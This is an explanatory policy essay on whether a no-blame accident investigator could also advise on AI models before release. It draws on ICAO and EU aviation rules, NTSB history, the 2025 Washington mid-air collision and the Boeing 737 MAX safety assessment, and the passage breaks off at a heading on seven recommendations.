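# Can an independent accident investigator also advise on AI safety before deployment?

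## No-blame investigation and advice given before an accident

An accident investigation body is a public organisation that works out why an aircraft crashed, a train derailed or a chemical plant exploded, so that others can stop it happening again. It carries out no-blame investigations, which are inquiries intended only to prevent recurrence that leave fault and liability to the courts and other authorities. Here, an investigator is a body that carries out such inquiries and has no power to license or punish. A regulator can make binding rules, grant or refuse approval, or impose penalties.

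Investigators mostly work on things that have already gone wrong, but some also advise on systems that have not yet failed or are not yet in use. Whether an investigator can do both is now a question in AI policy because several proposals call for an AI incident agency, a public body that would investigate serious failures of AI systems. Such an agency would learn a lot about how AI systems fail, so governments and companies would have an obvious reason to ask its opinion of the next model before release. If that model then failed, the agency would have to investigate a system on which it had already given an opinion.

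### How an investigation runs

Independent investigation of this kind began in aviation. The Chicago Convention of 1944 requires a country to hold an inquiry when an aircraft accident occurs on its territory, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, adopted the first detailed rules in 1951. The current edition, ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), makes the prevention of accidents and incidents the "sole objective" of an investigation and states that it is "not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". A country may depart from these standards if it notifies ICAO, so most of their force comes from national law.

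The country where the accident happened first notifies the countries where the aircraft is registered and where its operator, designer and manufacturer are based. It appoints an investigator-in-charge, who has unrestricted access to the wreckage, flight recorders and air traffic records, and control over them. Each of the other countries may send a representative, who may bring advisers from the airline or the manufacturer. The company whose product failed can therefore have people inside the inquiry. They work under the investigator's control, must hand over all relevant information, and may not disclose what the inquiry is finding.

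Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robot Accident Investigation* that accidents with household and care robots should be investigated as rigorously as air crashes. They set out three questions that an investigation answers: what happened; why it happened and what that reveals about weaknesses in the system; and how people can change the system to prevent similar events.

For accidents that attract wide attention, ICAO recommends a public preliminary report within thirty days, confined to established facts and the progress of the inquiry. The investigator later sends a draft of the final report to the participating countries, which have thirty days to comment, or sixty if they ask for more time. The investigator must either amend the draft to reflect a comment or, if the commenting country prefers, print the comment as an appendix. The final report should appear within twelve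 months; if it doesn't, the investigator must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. The investigating country must reopen a closed case if new and significant evidence emerges.

Most reports end in safety recommendations, which are published advice that the recipient may have to answer but need not follow. Under Annex 13, a country that receives one has ninety days to describe what it has done or is considering, or to explain why it will do nothing. European Union law then gives the investigator sixty days to tell the recipient whether the reply is adequate. BEA, the French air accident investigator, follows each recommendation for anything from a few months to several years. It closes some files while still in public disagreement with the recipient, because it has no power to do more than disagree publicly.

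### Why courts and regulators stay outside

Accident investigations are kept separate from court proceedings so that witnesses will speak openly. The European Transport Safety Council, a non-profit group in Brussels, gives the standard argument in *Independence in Investigation of Transport Accidents* (2019). An investigator needs answers from everyone involved, including about their own mistakes. But a criminal suspect has a right to silence, and a party to a civil claim has good financial reasons to withhold information. If the investigation is combined with either proceeding, people will withhold the same information from the investigator.

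ICAO therefore requires countries to keep the investigation separate from any judicial or administrative proceedings over blame. It also gives special status to protected evidence, which is testimony and records given to an investigator that the law restricts from other uses, such as prosecution. This evidence includes witness statements, cockpit voice recordings, medical information, the investigators' own analysis and the draft report. ICAO reasons that people may stop disclosing such material openly to investigators if it is used for other purposes.

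A designated authority, often a court, may still release a protected record if the benefit outweighs the likely harm to present and future investigations. If someone wants the record for legal proceedings, the authority must first be satisfied that a material fact cannot be settled without it. Winfield and colleagues write that information from major aviation investigations may be used only for safety purposes. This slightly overstates the restriction, since EU law also allows disclosure after weighing the benefit against the harm.

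Separating the inquiry from blame also changes what investigators look at. Stoop and Kahan (2005), in *Flying is the safest way to travel*, describe a Dutch railway accident board dating from 1956. The board reasoned that the railway company and the government inspectorate together already dealt with blame, so it could add something only by asking different questions. It studied training, equipment, signalling and management instead of disciplining drivers.

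Regulators stay out of investigations for another reason, which is that they approved the aircraft and wrote the rules for flying it, so their own decisions may be among the causes. ETSC says regulators cannot investigate independently because "their own procedures and previous actions may come into question", and the US Congress used similar reasoning in 1974 when it made the country's transport investigator fully independent. ETSC also proposes a stricter principle, that investigators must have had no involvement in the event "or in the circumstances under which it took place". Read literally, that principle is a problem for any investigator that gives advice early, because a body that reviewed an aircraft before its first flight had at least some part in the circumstances of a later crash.

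### Degrees of looking ahead

Advance advice is advice given before a system or class of systems is released or returned to service. General advice concerns a class of systems or the rules for them. System-specific advice concerns one named product, model or facility. Investigators can give advance advice in several ways, which differ greatly in how much evidence supports them and how closely they involve the investigator in the decision.

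The mildest form is an urgent recommendation made during an inquiry. ICAO requires investigators to recommend, at any stage, any preventive action they think must be taken promptly. By then an accident has happened and physical evidence exists, but the analysis is unfinished. The advice usually concerns aircraft already flying. It becomes advance advice about a specific system when the authorities have grounded a fleet and the investigator comments on what should change before it flies again.

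A finished inquiry into one accident can also produce recommendations about future designs and lead to changes in other aircraft. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) made 31 recommendations after an accident at Manchester in 1985. According to the AAIB's *What is a safety recommendation*, they led to far-reaching changes in aircraft cabins.

A safety study is an investigator's research on a hazard rather than on a single accident, and may draw on many accidents, near misses or surveys. The method is older than most of the bodies that now use it. Stoop and Kahan point to a 1948 work by Flanagan and colleagues, who surveyed US Army Air Corps crews about what made missions succeed or fail and found that human performance mattered more than the technology of the aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issues recommendations after both accident investigations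 and safety studies. Accidents and incidents still lead to recommendations more often than studies do, at least in the one year of European figures in EASA's *2013 Annual Safety Recommendations Review*. The 98 final recommendations that EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, received that year came from 43 occurrences and only three studies.

An investigator who comments on a proposed rule moves further from investigating accidents, and the rule may cover a technology that has never had one. But the regulator still writes the rule and is responsible for it, and the investigator's advice remains general.

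Reviewing a named system before release is different. The investigator would examine one aircraft, plant or AI model and give an opinion, but the owner or the regulator would still make the decision. In AI, organisations called evaluators do this kind of work by testing models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, often before release. The new system has not yet had an accident, so the opinion has to rest on tests, design documents and comparison with other systems.

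A body that grants or refuses formal approval is regulating rather than advising, whatever its name. The line between the two is easy to draw in law but harder to maintain in practice, because a minister who never overrules the reviewer has in effect given the reviewer a veto.

### What European law allows

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) shows how a legislator can let an investigator try to prevent accidents before they happen without involving it in regulation. The 1994 directive it replaced aimed only to prevent each accident from recurring. A presentation of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on investigation and prevention of accidents and incidents* (2009) listed "pro-active prevention" among the aims of the new law.

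Article 4(2) requires the investigator to be functionally independent of the authorities responsible for airworthiness, certification, licensing and air traffic control, and of anyone else whose interests could conflict with its task. Article 4(4) allows a member state to also entrust its investigator with gathering and analysing aviation safety information, in particular to prevent accidents, provided that these activities do not affect the investigator's independence and "entail no responsibility in regulatory, administrative or standards matters".

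The word "studies" appears not in that article but in Article 17(2), which lets an investigator issue recommendations based on studies, a series of investigations, or any other activity under Article 4(4). These recommendations are optional, whereas Article 17(1) requires an investigator to recommend urgent action during an inquiry. Neither kind of recommendation creates a presumption of blame. Article 7 goes further towards general advice by setting up a network of the heads of the national investigators, whose tasks include advising EU institutions on "all aspects of development and implementation of Union policies and rules" that concern investigations and accident prevention.

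The regulation clearly allows studies, recommendations based on them and advice on rules, and rules out any part in granting certificates. It does not mention reviewing a named aircraft type before certification. An unsolicited analysis would seem to fit the wording of Article 4(4). A review required for certification would probably fail the second condition, because it would give the investigator an administrative responsibility. For the first condition, the regulation sets no test of when a study starts to affect independence.

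Article 14 divides protected evidence into two lists. Witness statements, cockpit voice recordings and investigators' notes may be used only for safety investigations, unless a competent authority orders disclosure. Air traffic control recordings and communications between those who operated the aircraft may also be used for other work to improve aviation safety. On a plain reading, an investigator writing advance advice could use the second list but not the first, except for what its reports had already made public.

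Article 8 covers the reverse case, in which the regulator takes part in the investigation. EASA may join an inquiry as an adviser if it has no conflict of interest. Its representative may examine the wreckage and suggest questions for witnesses, but may not listen to cockpit recordings or attend the sessions that settle causes and recommendations. This arrangement shows how two bodies can share facts while keeping their judgments separate, and it could be applied, with the roles reversed, to an investigator that helps with a pre-release review.

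### How advance advice could do harm

The most direct danger is self-review, the conflict that arises when a body investigates the failure of something it advised on. ETSC's objection to regulators applies here in a weaker form, because an adviser does not certify the system. But a finding that the earlier review missed an obvious fault would still embarrass the reviewers and their colleagues writing the accident report. The investigators would therefore have a motive to dwell on causes outside the scope of the review.

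Ordinary recommendations already carry some of this risk. If an airline adopts a recommended repair and the aircraft crashes again, the investigator has to judge its own advice. People generally don't consider this a reason for investigators to stop making recommendations. Self-review is therefore a matter of degree, and it probably increases as the advice becomes more specific and the decision-maker relies on it more.

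Prejudgment is a public position taken earlier that makes a later finding look decided in advance. It can damage an investigation even if the investigators are scrupulous, because others can reasonably doubt their impartiality. If a body publicly warned against a system that later failed, the manufacturer will say that the body had decided its findings before the accident. If the body had supported the system, the victims will say that the findings were decided in the manufacturer's favour. This argument is an inference from ETSC's general advice to avoid "any semblance of conflict of interest". It is much weaker if the body had only listed open questions about the system than if it had declared the system safe.

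Firms might also become less candid. Engineers talk to an investigator partly because it cannot hurt their employer. If the same staff may publish a view of the employer's next product, the engineers have a reason to be guarded. A company might also refuse a voluntary review because the documents it handed over could appear in a later accident report. ICAO's warning about lost candour concerns the disclosure of records and their use in legal proceedings, and whether advice has a similar effect is an empirical question.

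Giving advice before a release also exposes the investigator to political pressure. After a crash, the public wants an explanation, and much of the commercial damage is already done. Before a release, an adverse opinion costs a company money because of a harm that nobody has yet seen. The company can complain to the ministers and legislators who set the investigator's budget, and its complaint may be fair, since the opinion could be wrong and no event will ever show it. A favourable opinion is risky too, because the company can advertise it as a public endorsement.

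Advice also takes staff away from investigations. The European Union requires each national authority to have at least one investigator able to lead the inquiry into a major air accident, and some authorities may have few more than that. An accident can happen at any time, including when staff are busy with a pre-release review tied to a company's launch date. In a small agency, one major review could delay an inquiry past its twelve-month target. This is the easiest of the dangers to fix, since more money would allow more hiring, but a new agency is unlikely to start with much.

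### The case for advising early

Investigators know how systems fail. Stoop and Kahan trace several principles of aircraft design, including fail-safe construction, damage tolerance and crashworthiness, to a few showcase investigations. Well-known inquiries also found deficiencies some way removed from the event that triggered the accident. A manufacturer knows its own product better than any outsider does, but an investigator has repeatedly seen how a design fault combines with poor training, a maintenance shortcut and weak oversight. An investigator also has no product to sell and no earlier approval to defend.

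The effect of this knowledge is less certain than its advocates sometimes suggest. Stoop and Kahan calculate that aviation's safety performance improved by a factor of 200 between 1945 and 2004, but they say it is still debated whether accident investigation was a main contributor.

The other argument for advance advice is that an investigator who may speak only after an accident has to wait until somebody is hurt to say what it knows. Aviation investigations have long covered more than accidents. Under ICAO's definition, a serious incident differs from an accident only in its result, and countries must investigate serious incidents to aircraft of more than 2,250 kilograms. European investigators may also investigate less serious incidents when they expect to learn from them. Advising before anything has happened would extend this approach, but it is a large step because even a near miss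 leaves recordings and witnesses.

Stoop and Dekker (2012), in *Are safety investigations pro-active?*, respond to the complaint that investigations are obsolete because they are reactive, and that more modern methods of safety assessment should replace them. The main alternative was the safety management system, an organisation's continuous process for finding and controlling hazards. Stoop and Dekker answer that such systems are also hard to judge by their measured performance. They argue that investigations have their own domain, where accidents are improbable but have major consequences, and where the investigator acts as a "public safety assessor". They conclude that investigations are a distinct approach to safety, "neither reactive, nor proactive".

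This partly supports the case for early advice. If the investigator's real skill is diagnosis, it can be used without a crash. But Stoop and Dekker are defending investigation against replacement, which is different from proposing that investigators review products. They also want investigators to adopt more sophisticated theories, particularly non-linear ones, in which effects need not be proportionate to their causes. An investigator advising before any accident would depend on theory more than usual, because there would be no wreckage to check it against.

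The value of an investigator's advice before deployment therefore depends largely on how well lessons from past failures apply to a system without a history. They probably apply well to a new airliner built on familiar principles. With a new kind of technology, general lessons may still hold (keeping good records, reporting near misses, not relying on a single safeguard), but a verdict on one product needs evidence about that product. General advice is therefore easier to justify than system-specific advice, because the investigator is more likely to be right and will have less to defend later.

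### Questions to ask of each case

The arguments on both sides are mostly about what might happen. We can test them against the record of bodies that have given advice before an accident, if we ask the same questions about each body.

1. What evidence did the advice rest on? It may have been a completed investigation, a set of near misses, tests of the system, or reasoning by analogy.
2. Was the advice general or system-specific?
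3. Could the body block release? The legal answer may differ from the practical one, if the decision-maker always followed the advice.
4. Did the body later investigate something it had advised on? Where it never did, a clean record shows little about self-review, because the conflict had no chance to arise.
5. Who objected, and on what grounds? A company with a product at stake has an interest in calling its critic biased. The same complaint counts for more when it comes from witnesses, victims or other investigators.

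## The US National Transportation Safety Board

The NTSB is a useful first case because the United States tried several ways of combining investigation with regulation before creating a separate board, and because that board gives its advice more publicly than most investigators do. The president appoints its five members and the Senate confirms them. According to its *2024 Annual Report to Congress*, the NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant railway, road, shipping, pipeline and commercial space flight accidents. In 2024 it adopted more than 1,200 investigative reports and issued more than 130 safety recommendations.

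The board cannot regulate. Its one judicial task is to hear appeals from people penalised by the Coast Guard or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. These appeals have little to do with accident investigation, but they are now relevant to whether the law can protect the board's members from dismissal.

### From a government department to an independent board

The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Department of Commerce responsible for promoting aviation, licensing pilots and aircraft, running the navigation beacons and investigating crashes. In 1935 an airliner crashed in Missouri and killed a US senator, Bronson Cutting. The department put much of the blame on the airline, while a Senate committee criticised the department's navigation aids. The department had therefore investigated a crash that it may have helped cause.

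Congress responded in 1938 by creating a three-member Air Safety Board, which could investigate and make recommendations but not regulate. It was part of the same organisation as the new aviation regulator but worked separately from it. In 1940 President Roosevelt abolished the board in a reorganisation, over the objections of the airline pilots' union, and transferred its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB).

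The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) wrote safety rules, awarded airline routes, controlled fares and investigated accidents, so investigators who found fault with the rules were criticizing their own employer. Congress reduced this conflict in 1958 by giving responsibility for safety rules to the new agency that became the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The CAB kept investigating accidents until 1967, when the NTSB took over and began covering other kinds of transport as well. The NTSB reached its own findings, but it was part of the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA, and it depended on the department for money and administration.

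The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation. At the start of the Act, Congress wrote that the board has to investigate accidents in industries that other agencies regulate, continually review those agencies' rules and practices, and reach conclusions that may be critical of them or their officials. It found that no agency could do this properly unless it was "totally separate and independent from any other department, bureau, commission, or agency".

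This reasoning covers more than accidents, because Congress made the board independent partly so that it could continually review another agency's rules, which is a form of general advice. Legislators in 1974 therefore saw no conflict between investigating and advising, only between investigating and belonging to the body that makes the decisions. The argument is harder to apply to reviewing a specific product before release, because the investigator could later have to judge its own advice.

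### The power to study and the duty to answer

By law, the NTSB must carry out special studies of transport safety and assess how well other government bodies prevent accidents. It can therefore start work on a hazard without waiting for an accident or an invitation. The Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, must reply in writing to each recommendation within ninety days, giving either a timetable for adopting it or reasons for refusing it. Manufacturers, airlines and state governments have no equivalent duty.

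A recommendation may achieve little on its own, as a case from the board's early years shows. In 1972 a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Ontario, and the crew landed the plane. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require changes to the door and to the cabin floor, which had partly collapsed. The FAA left the manufacturer to arrange changes to the door voluntarily. In March 1974 the same kind of failure brought down a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, killing 346 people. A duty to reply would at least have put the FAA's judgment on the record, but it would not necessarily have prevented the crash, since the FAA could have replied that voluntary changes were enough.

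Recipients accepted and implemented more than 80 percent of the nearly 9,000 recommendations the NTSB issued between 1967 and 1995, according to a review by a former NTSB executive cited in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025). The board has now issued more than 15,800, according to its *Safety Recommendations* page. In 2025 it issued 131, of which 14 were urgent. It closed 67 with an acceptable response and nine with an unacceptable one.

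These figures somewhat overstate the board's success. A recommendation usually takes several years to close, and those that recipients resist can stay open much longer. While open, they count as neither successes nor failures. The rate also measures whether recipients agreed with the advice, not whether it prevented accidents. Still, the board has persuaded most recipients without any power to compel them, and it would struggle to do that if they thought it biased.

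### How the board makes a safety study

For a safety study, the board's research staff compare past accidents, where they can, with data on journeys that ended safely. They may also interview the people who do the work. The five board members then vote on the findings and recommendations. An accident report names a probable cause, but a study does not have to, because it is not about a single event.

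The board's 1995 study *Aviation Safety in Alaska* is an example with a traceable outcome. Many Alaskan settlements have no road and rely on small aircraft to carry passengers, food and post. The board examined accident records and interviewed pilots and operators. It found that pilots were under pressure to provide a reliable service even though weather reports and navigation aids were too sparse to support one. Among other things, it recommended that the FAA set up a demonstration of low-altitude instrument flying, so that pilots would not have to choose between cancelling a flight and trying to stay below the cloud.

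The FAA's response grew into a programme called Capstone. Around 2000 it began to fit commercial aircraft in south-western Alaska with satellite navigation and with ADS-B, a system in which each aircraft broadcasts its position and pilots can see nearby traffic on a cockpit display. The FAA later reported that the accident rate of the equipped aircraft fell by 47 percent between 2000 and 2004. Only part of that fall can be credited to the study, because the board had not asked for ADS-B itself and other safety work was under way in the region. But the study led the FAA to test a new technology where it was most needed, and the board had certified nothing and had no stake in the equipment.

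The NTSB's studies have had critics. *An Activist NTSB?*, an opinion piece in the aviation magazine FLYING, objected when the board proposed to look for hazards before they caused crashes and asked for the confidential data that airlines record on routine flights. It argued that the board, which was four years behind in publishing its annual analyses of accident data, should catch up before seeking new sources. This complaint about workload has some merit. The NTSB has told Congress that limited resources kept it from conducting some railway and transit investigations, though it did not cite the studies as a cause.

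### Companies inside the investigation

The NTSB has about 400 employees, too few to include an expert on every engine, signalling system and ship. It gets the missing expertise through the party system, in which organisations connected with an accident supply specialists to the inquiry. The parties may include the manufacturer, the airline, a trade union and the FAA. The board excludes lawyers, insurers and people who represent claimants.

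The specialists work in groups, each led by an NTSB investigator and assigned a subject such as engines or flight recorders. They help collect the facts and check that the group has recorded them correctly. The board's own staff then analyze the facts, and its five members decide the probable cause. A party may submit proposed conclusions to the board, but it has no vote.

This arrangement gives the board people who know the product, and the company learns quickly about a fault that might exist in the rest of its fleet. But the company also has an interest in what the investigation concludes, because the facts its engineers help to establish may later matter in lawsuits worth far more than the aircraft.

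In *Safety in the Skies*, a study for the US research institute RAND, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that the system works well in most circumstances, despite inherent conflicts of interest that could damage the integrity of an investigation or appear to. They were at least as worried about the board itself, because poor control of information and a lack of training, equipment and facilities seriously threatened its ability to lead investigations. The two problems are connected, since an investigator who lacks expertise has to rely more on the parties. The board's facilities and methods have changed over the past 26 years, but the conflict of interest is built into the arrangement.

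The party system supports one argument for advance advice and one against it. It shows that an investigation can work despite a serious conflict of interest if strict rules limit what the conflicted people may do. An investigator could treat its own former advisers in the same way, by letting them explain what they had reviewed and keeping them out of the analysis. But the system also makes the board unusually dependent on goodwill. Although the board can subpoena documents, it relies on engineers being willing to mention worries that nobody has asked about. If public advice made companies or the FAA hostile, that willingness would suffer first.

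### Campaigning in public

In addition to sending letters, the NTSB published the Most Wanted List from 1990 to 2023, a selection of the safety improvements it most wanted others to make. Roggow notes that the board chose issues that needed public visibility and could be improved nationally. The improvements were also supposed to be achievable in a reasonable time, yet several issues stayed on the list for years.

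The board has since retired the list. Roggow describes a move from publicising unresolved problems to publicising successes, because the board now highlights a few implemented recommendations each month. But in 2024 the NTSB also added a section to its website for important recommendations that still need action, so it still lists unresolved problems publicly, though without the annual publicity.

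Roggow also studied how recipients write to the board, using software to rate the sentiment of correspondence about 187 aviation recommendations issued between 2015 and 2019, when the list was still running. Each recommendation had between two and several dozen letters. The tone changed little over time or from one exchange to the next, although it differed between recipients and where the board had rated a response unacceptable. The results show no sign that years of public pressure soured the relationship, but official letters tend to be polite whatever their writers think, and the software cannot detect sarcasm.

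### The Washington collision

A much harder test began on January 29, 2025, when an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. In January 2026 the NTSB concluded that the FAA had allowed helicopters to fly close to the airport without safeguards to separate them from airliners, and had failed to act on data and earlier recommendations to move the helicopter traffic. The board issued 50 recommendations.

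The most disputed recommendation concerned ADS-B In, which receives position broadcasts from other aircraft and shows pilots the surrounding traffic. Aircraft near busy airports must already carry ADS-B Out, which sends these broadcasts, but they are not required to carry ADS-B In, which the NTSB had recommended since 2008. The board's simulations showed that such a system could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*).

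In December 2025, before the board had finished its investigation, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, one of two competing bills, which required ADS-B In. In February 2026 the bill's sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz, asked the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, whether the accident would have happened if the bill had been law. She replied that it "wouldn't have occurred", according to Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash*. Her answer went beyond the simulation, which showed that the crews could have had a warning. They would probably have used it, but no simulation can establish what two crews would have done with the extra time.

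Later that month the ROTOR Act fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed under the House's fast-track procedure. House leaders had introduced their own bill, the ALERT Act, which directed the FAA to draft a rule requiring the best locator technology, without specifying ADS-B In, and exempted business jets and small aircraft in some airspace. Homendy called the bill's requirements "watered-down", according to AM 590 The Answer's *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down'* (2026). She objected most to supporters presenting the bill as the NTSB's recommendations. The full board then wrote to two House committees that it could not support the bill at that stage, and published a side-by-side comparison of the bill with its recommendations.

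The leaders of the House transport committee, Sam Graves and Rick Larsen, declined to answer Homendy's criticism that day. They had already said that their bill effectively addressed all 50 recommendations, and they defended their slower approach by stressing the importance of "getting this right". Both sides claimed to be carrying out the board's advice and neither accused it of bias, which suggests that they still considered it credible.

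The House passed its bill by 396 votes to 10 in April. In September the board rated the FAA's responses to 11 of 33 recommendations unacceptable. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'* (Shepardson, 2026) explains that this label can mean that an agency disagrees, has offered an inadequate alternative, or has taken too long. The FAA replied that it had completed reviews of helicopter routes in four cities, was reviewing routes in six major cities, and had issued a directive to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, had said in July that the agency could act on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. The board complained that the FAA still had not said whether it intended to write a rule.

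On December 7, 2026, the House and Senate committees announced a final text. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) describes a requirement for ADS-B In and a much narrower exemption for military flights that do not broadcast their position. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the requirement takes effect in 2031. Congress had not yet voted on the text when it was announced, and lawmakers expected to attach it to a larger year-end bill. The board got most of what it had asked for on this point, but the victims' families also lobbied hard, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

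### What the campaign cost

The board was giving general advice on rules for a class of aircraft, and by the time its chair testified, that advice rested on a completed investigation. The board could not block anything. It had urged the use of ADS-B In for 17 years before it investigated the accident and found that ADS-B In could have warned both crews. An opponent could have called this prejudgment, but none of the published replies from lawmakers or the FAA did. One reason may be that the finding rested on a simulation that others could examine. Another may be that the board put the main blame on the route and the FAA's oversight, and its position on cockpit displays gave it nothing to defend on either.

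Self-review could become a more serious problem if the bill passes. If two aircraft with ADS-B In were to collide because a crew misread the display or ignored too many alerts, the NTSB would have to investigate equipment that it had campaigned for by name, and its chair's confident testimony would be on the record. General advice does not remove self-review, but it does spread the responsibility, because Congress, the FAA and the manufacturers would each have made their own decisions after the board gave its advice.

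No evidence has emerged that the campaign reduced trust in the board or cooperation with it. The closest thing to a direct indication is a November 2026 talk by Warren Randolph, acting director of the NTSB's office of aviation safety, to a business aviation association in Washington. The original House bill would have partly exempted business aviation, which the board wanted to include. AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026) reports that Randolph called for the board, the FAA and industry to work together, and said that companies need protection from enforcement action before they will share information. He conceded that "we do have our challenges" and attributed them partly to the different authorities and agendas involved. The article mentions no company that had become less willing to help.

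This is weak evidence, because an NTSB official at an industry event would probably not announce a breakdown in relations. Lost candour is also hard to observe, since nobody records what witnesses leave out. The board's main opponents in this dispute were legislators and a regulator with a legal duty to respond to the board. A manufacturer facing a public judgment on its unreleased product would have different incentives.

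### Dismissal by the president

While the campaign was running, the board faced a more serious threat with no visible connection to its advice. The 1974 Act allows the president to remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On May 6, 2025, the Trump administration removed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, a Democrat whose term ran to the end of 2026. Democracy Forward, the legal group representing Brown, says the administration gave no cause. Brown sued, and later added a claim of racial discrimination. According to Fortune (2025), the administration argued that it needed no cause because the protection was unconstitutional.

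In March 2026 the White House dismissed a second member, Todd Inman, a Republican who had been the lead board member at the scene of the Washington collision. According to *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a ‘political hit job’* (Funk, 2026), the White House cited reports that he drank on the job, harassed staff, misused government resources and missed meetings. Inman denied all of it. The dismissal came eight days after the full board's letter against the House bill, but Funk does not link the two, and Homendy, who led the campaign, kept her post.

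The NTSB's website then listed three members, the minimum the board legally needs to act. The Senate had already confirmed a fourth, American Airlines executive John DeLeeuw, who was about to join. Without him, one more dismissal could have stopped the board from adopting reports while it had more than 1,000 investigations open. No dispute over the board's recommendations has come close to stopping it from adopting reports.

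The legal protection has since weakened. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that Congress could not restrict the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. They reasoned that officials who exercise the president's executive power must answer to the president, and they overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected members of such commissions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss the members of dozens of agencies at will. It lists making binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in the government's name as powers that bring an agency under the ruling.

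Accident investigation is none of these, and the Court left some room for bodies that do it. The Court declined to define executive power and said that not every office Congress creates necessarily has any. In support, it cited a passage on powers to investigate and inform from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). The NTSB only partly fits this description, because it also hears appeals against penalties, which looks a good deal like deciding cases in-house. In November 2026, federal judge Dabney Friedrich upheld Brown's removal and rejected the discrimination claim, according to *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (Moore, 2026).

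The same law would govern a new American agency for AI. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress could make such a commission independent. The president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for good cause, but no court would enforce the promise. Sunstein is describing a regulator that could make rules and impose penalties, the kind of body whose independence the ruling most threatens. An agency that only investigated and published advice would have a better claim to protection. Giving it the power to approve or block AI models would weaken that claim, even if the approvals did not harm its reputation for impartiality.

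## The Boeing 737 MAX

The NTSB's campaign for cockpit displays concerned a whole class of aircraft. In September 2019 the board advised on a specific model, the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators around the world had grounded after two crashes. The FAA had not yet decided whether the aircraft could fly again, and neither crash investigation was finished, so the board risked publicly committing itself to a view of the crashes before investigators had explained them.

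### Two crashes

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. On both aircraft, a sensor on the left side gave a false reading of the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The left sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the right. On the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees just after take-off, about 59 degrees higher than the right sensor's.

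The false readings activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added this software because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. MCAS relied on a single sensor and pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots could stop it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, it started again five seconds after they released them. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few.

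The FAA had issued emergency instructions nine days after the first crash, so the Ethiopian crew had some warning. They cut the electric power to the stabiliser, as instructed, but the aircraft was still set to fly nose-down and they could not turn the manual wheel to correct it. They then apparently switched the power back on. MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived. On March 13 the FAA grounded the MAX, after tracking data and wreckage suggested a link between the crashes.

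### What the simulator tests left out

Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations, and the NTSB took part because Boeing had designed and built the aircraft in the United States. The NTSB also examined how the FAA had approved MCAS. The resulting report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), drew on the preliminary accident reports and Boeing's safety analysis.

A manufacturer has to list the ways a flight control system could fail and rate each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic.

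That rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily notice the stabiliser moving and immediately use the switches to relieve the force on the controls. Boeing also assumed that, if the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, one that keeps moving when it should not. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

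Boeing then tested pilots in a simulator. It made the stabiliser move as fast and for as long as MCAS would have, so the pilots felt the control column grow heavier and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate a failed sensor, because it wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement whatever its cause.

But a false angle-of-attack reading affects more than MCAS, because aircraft computers also use the reading to detect a stall and to correct the airspeed and altitude displays. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that was not happening, and alerts appeared because the two sides of the cockpit disagreed about speed and height. These warnings had their own procedures. The crews were close to the ground and had to work out which problem to deal with first while the aircraft kept pushing its nose down.

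The NTSB compared Boeing's assumptions with how pilots responded on the two accident flights and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when a different crew faced the same fault. That crew cut the power to the stabiliser, restored it, saw the problem return and cut it again. They used the manual trim wheel for the rest of the flight and landed safely. The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The board concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots.

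Three flights are a small sample, but the criticism is also based on what Boeing told the board the simulator tests had covered. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman at the time, stressed that the report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions.

### Seven recommendations

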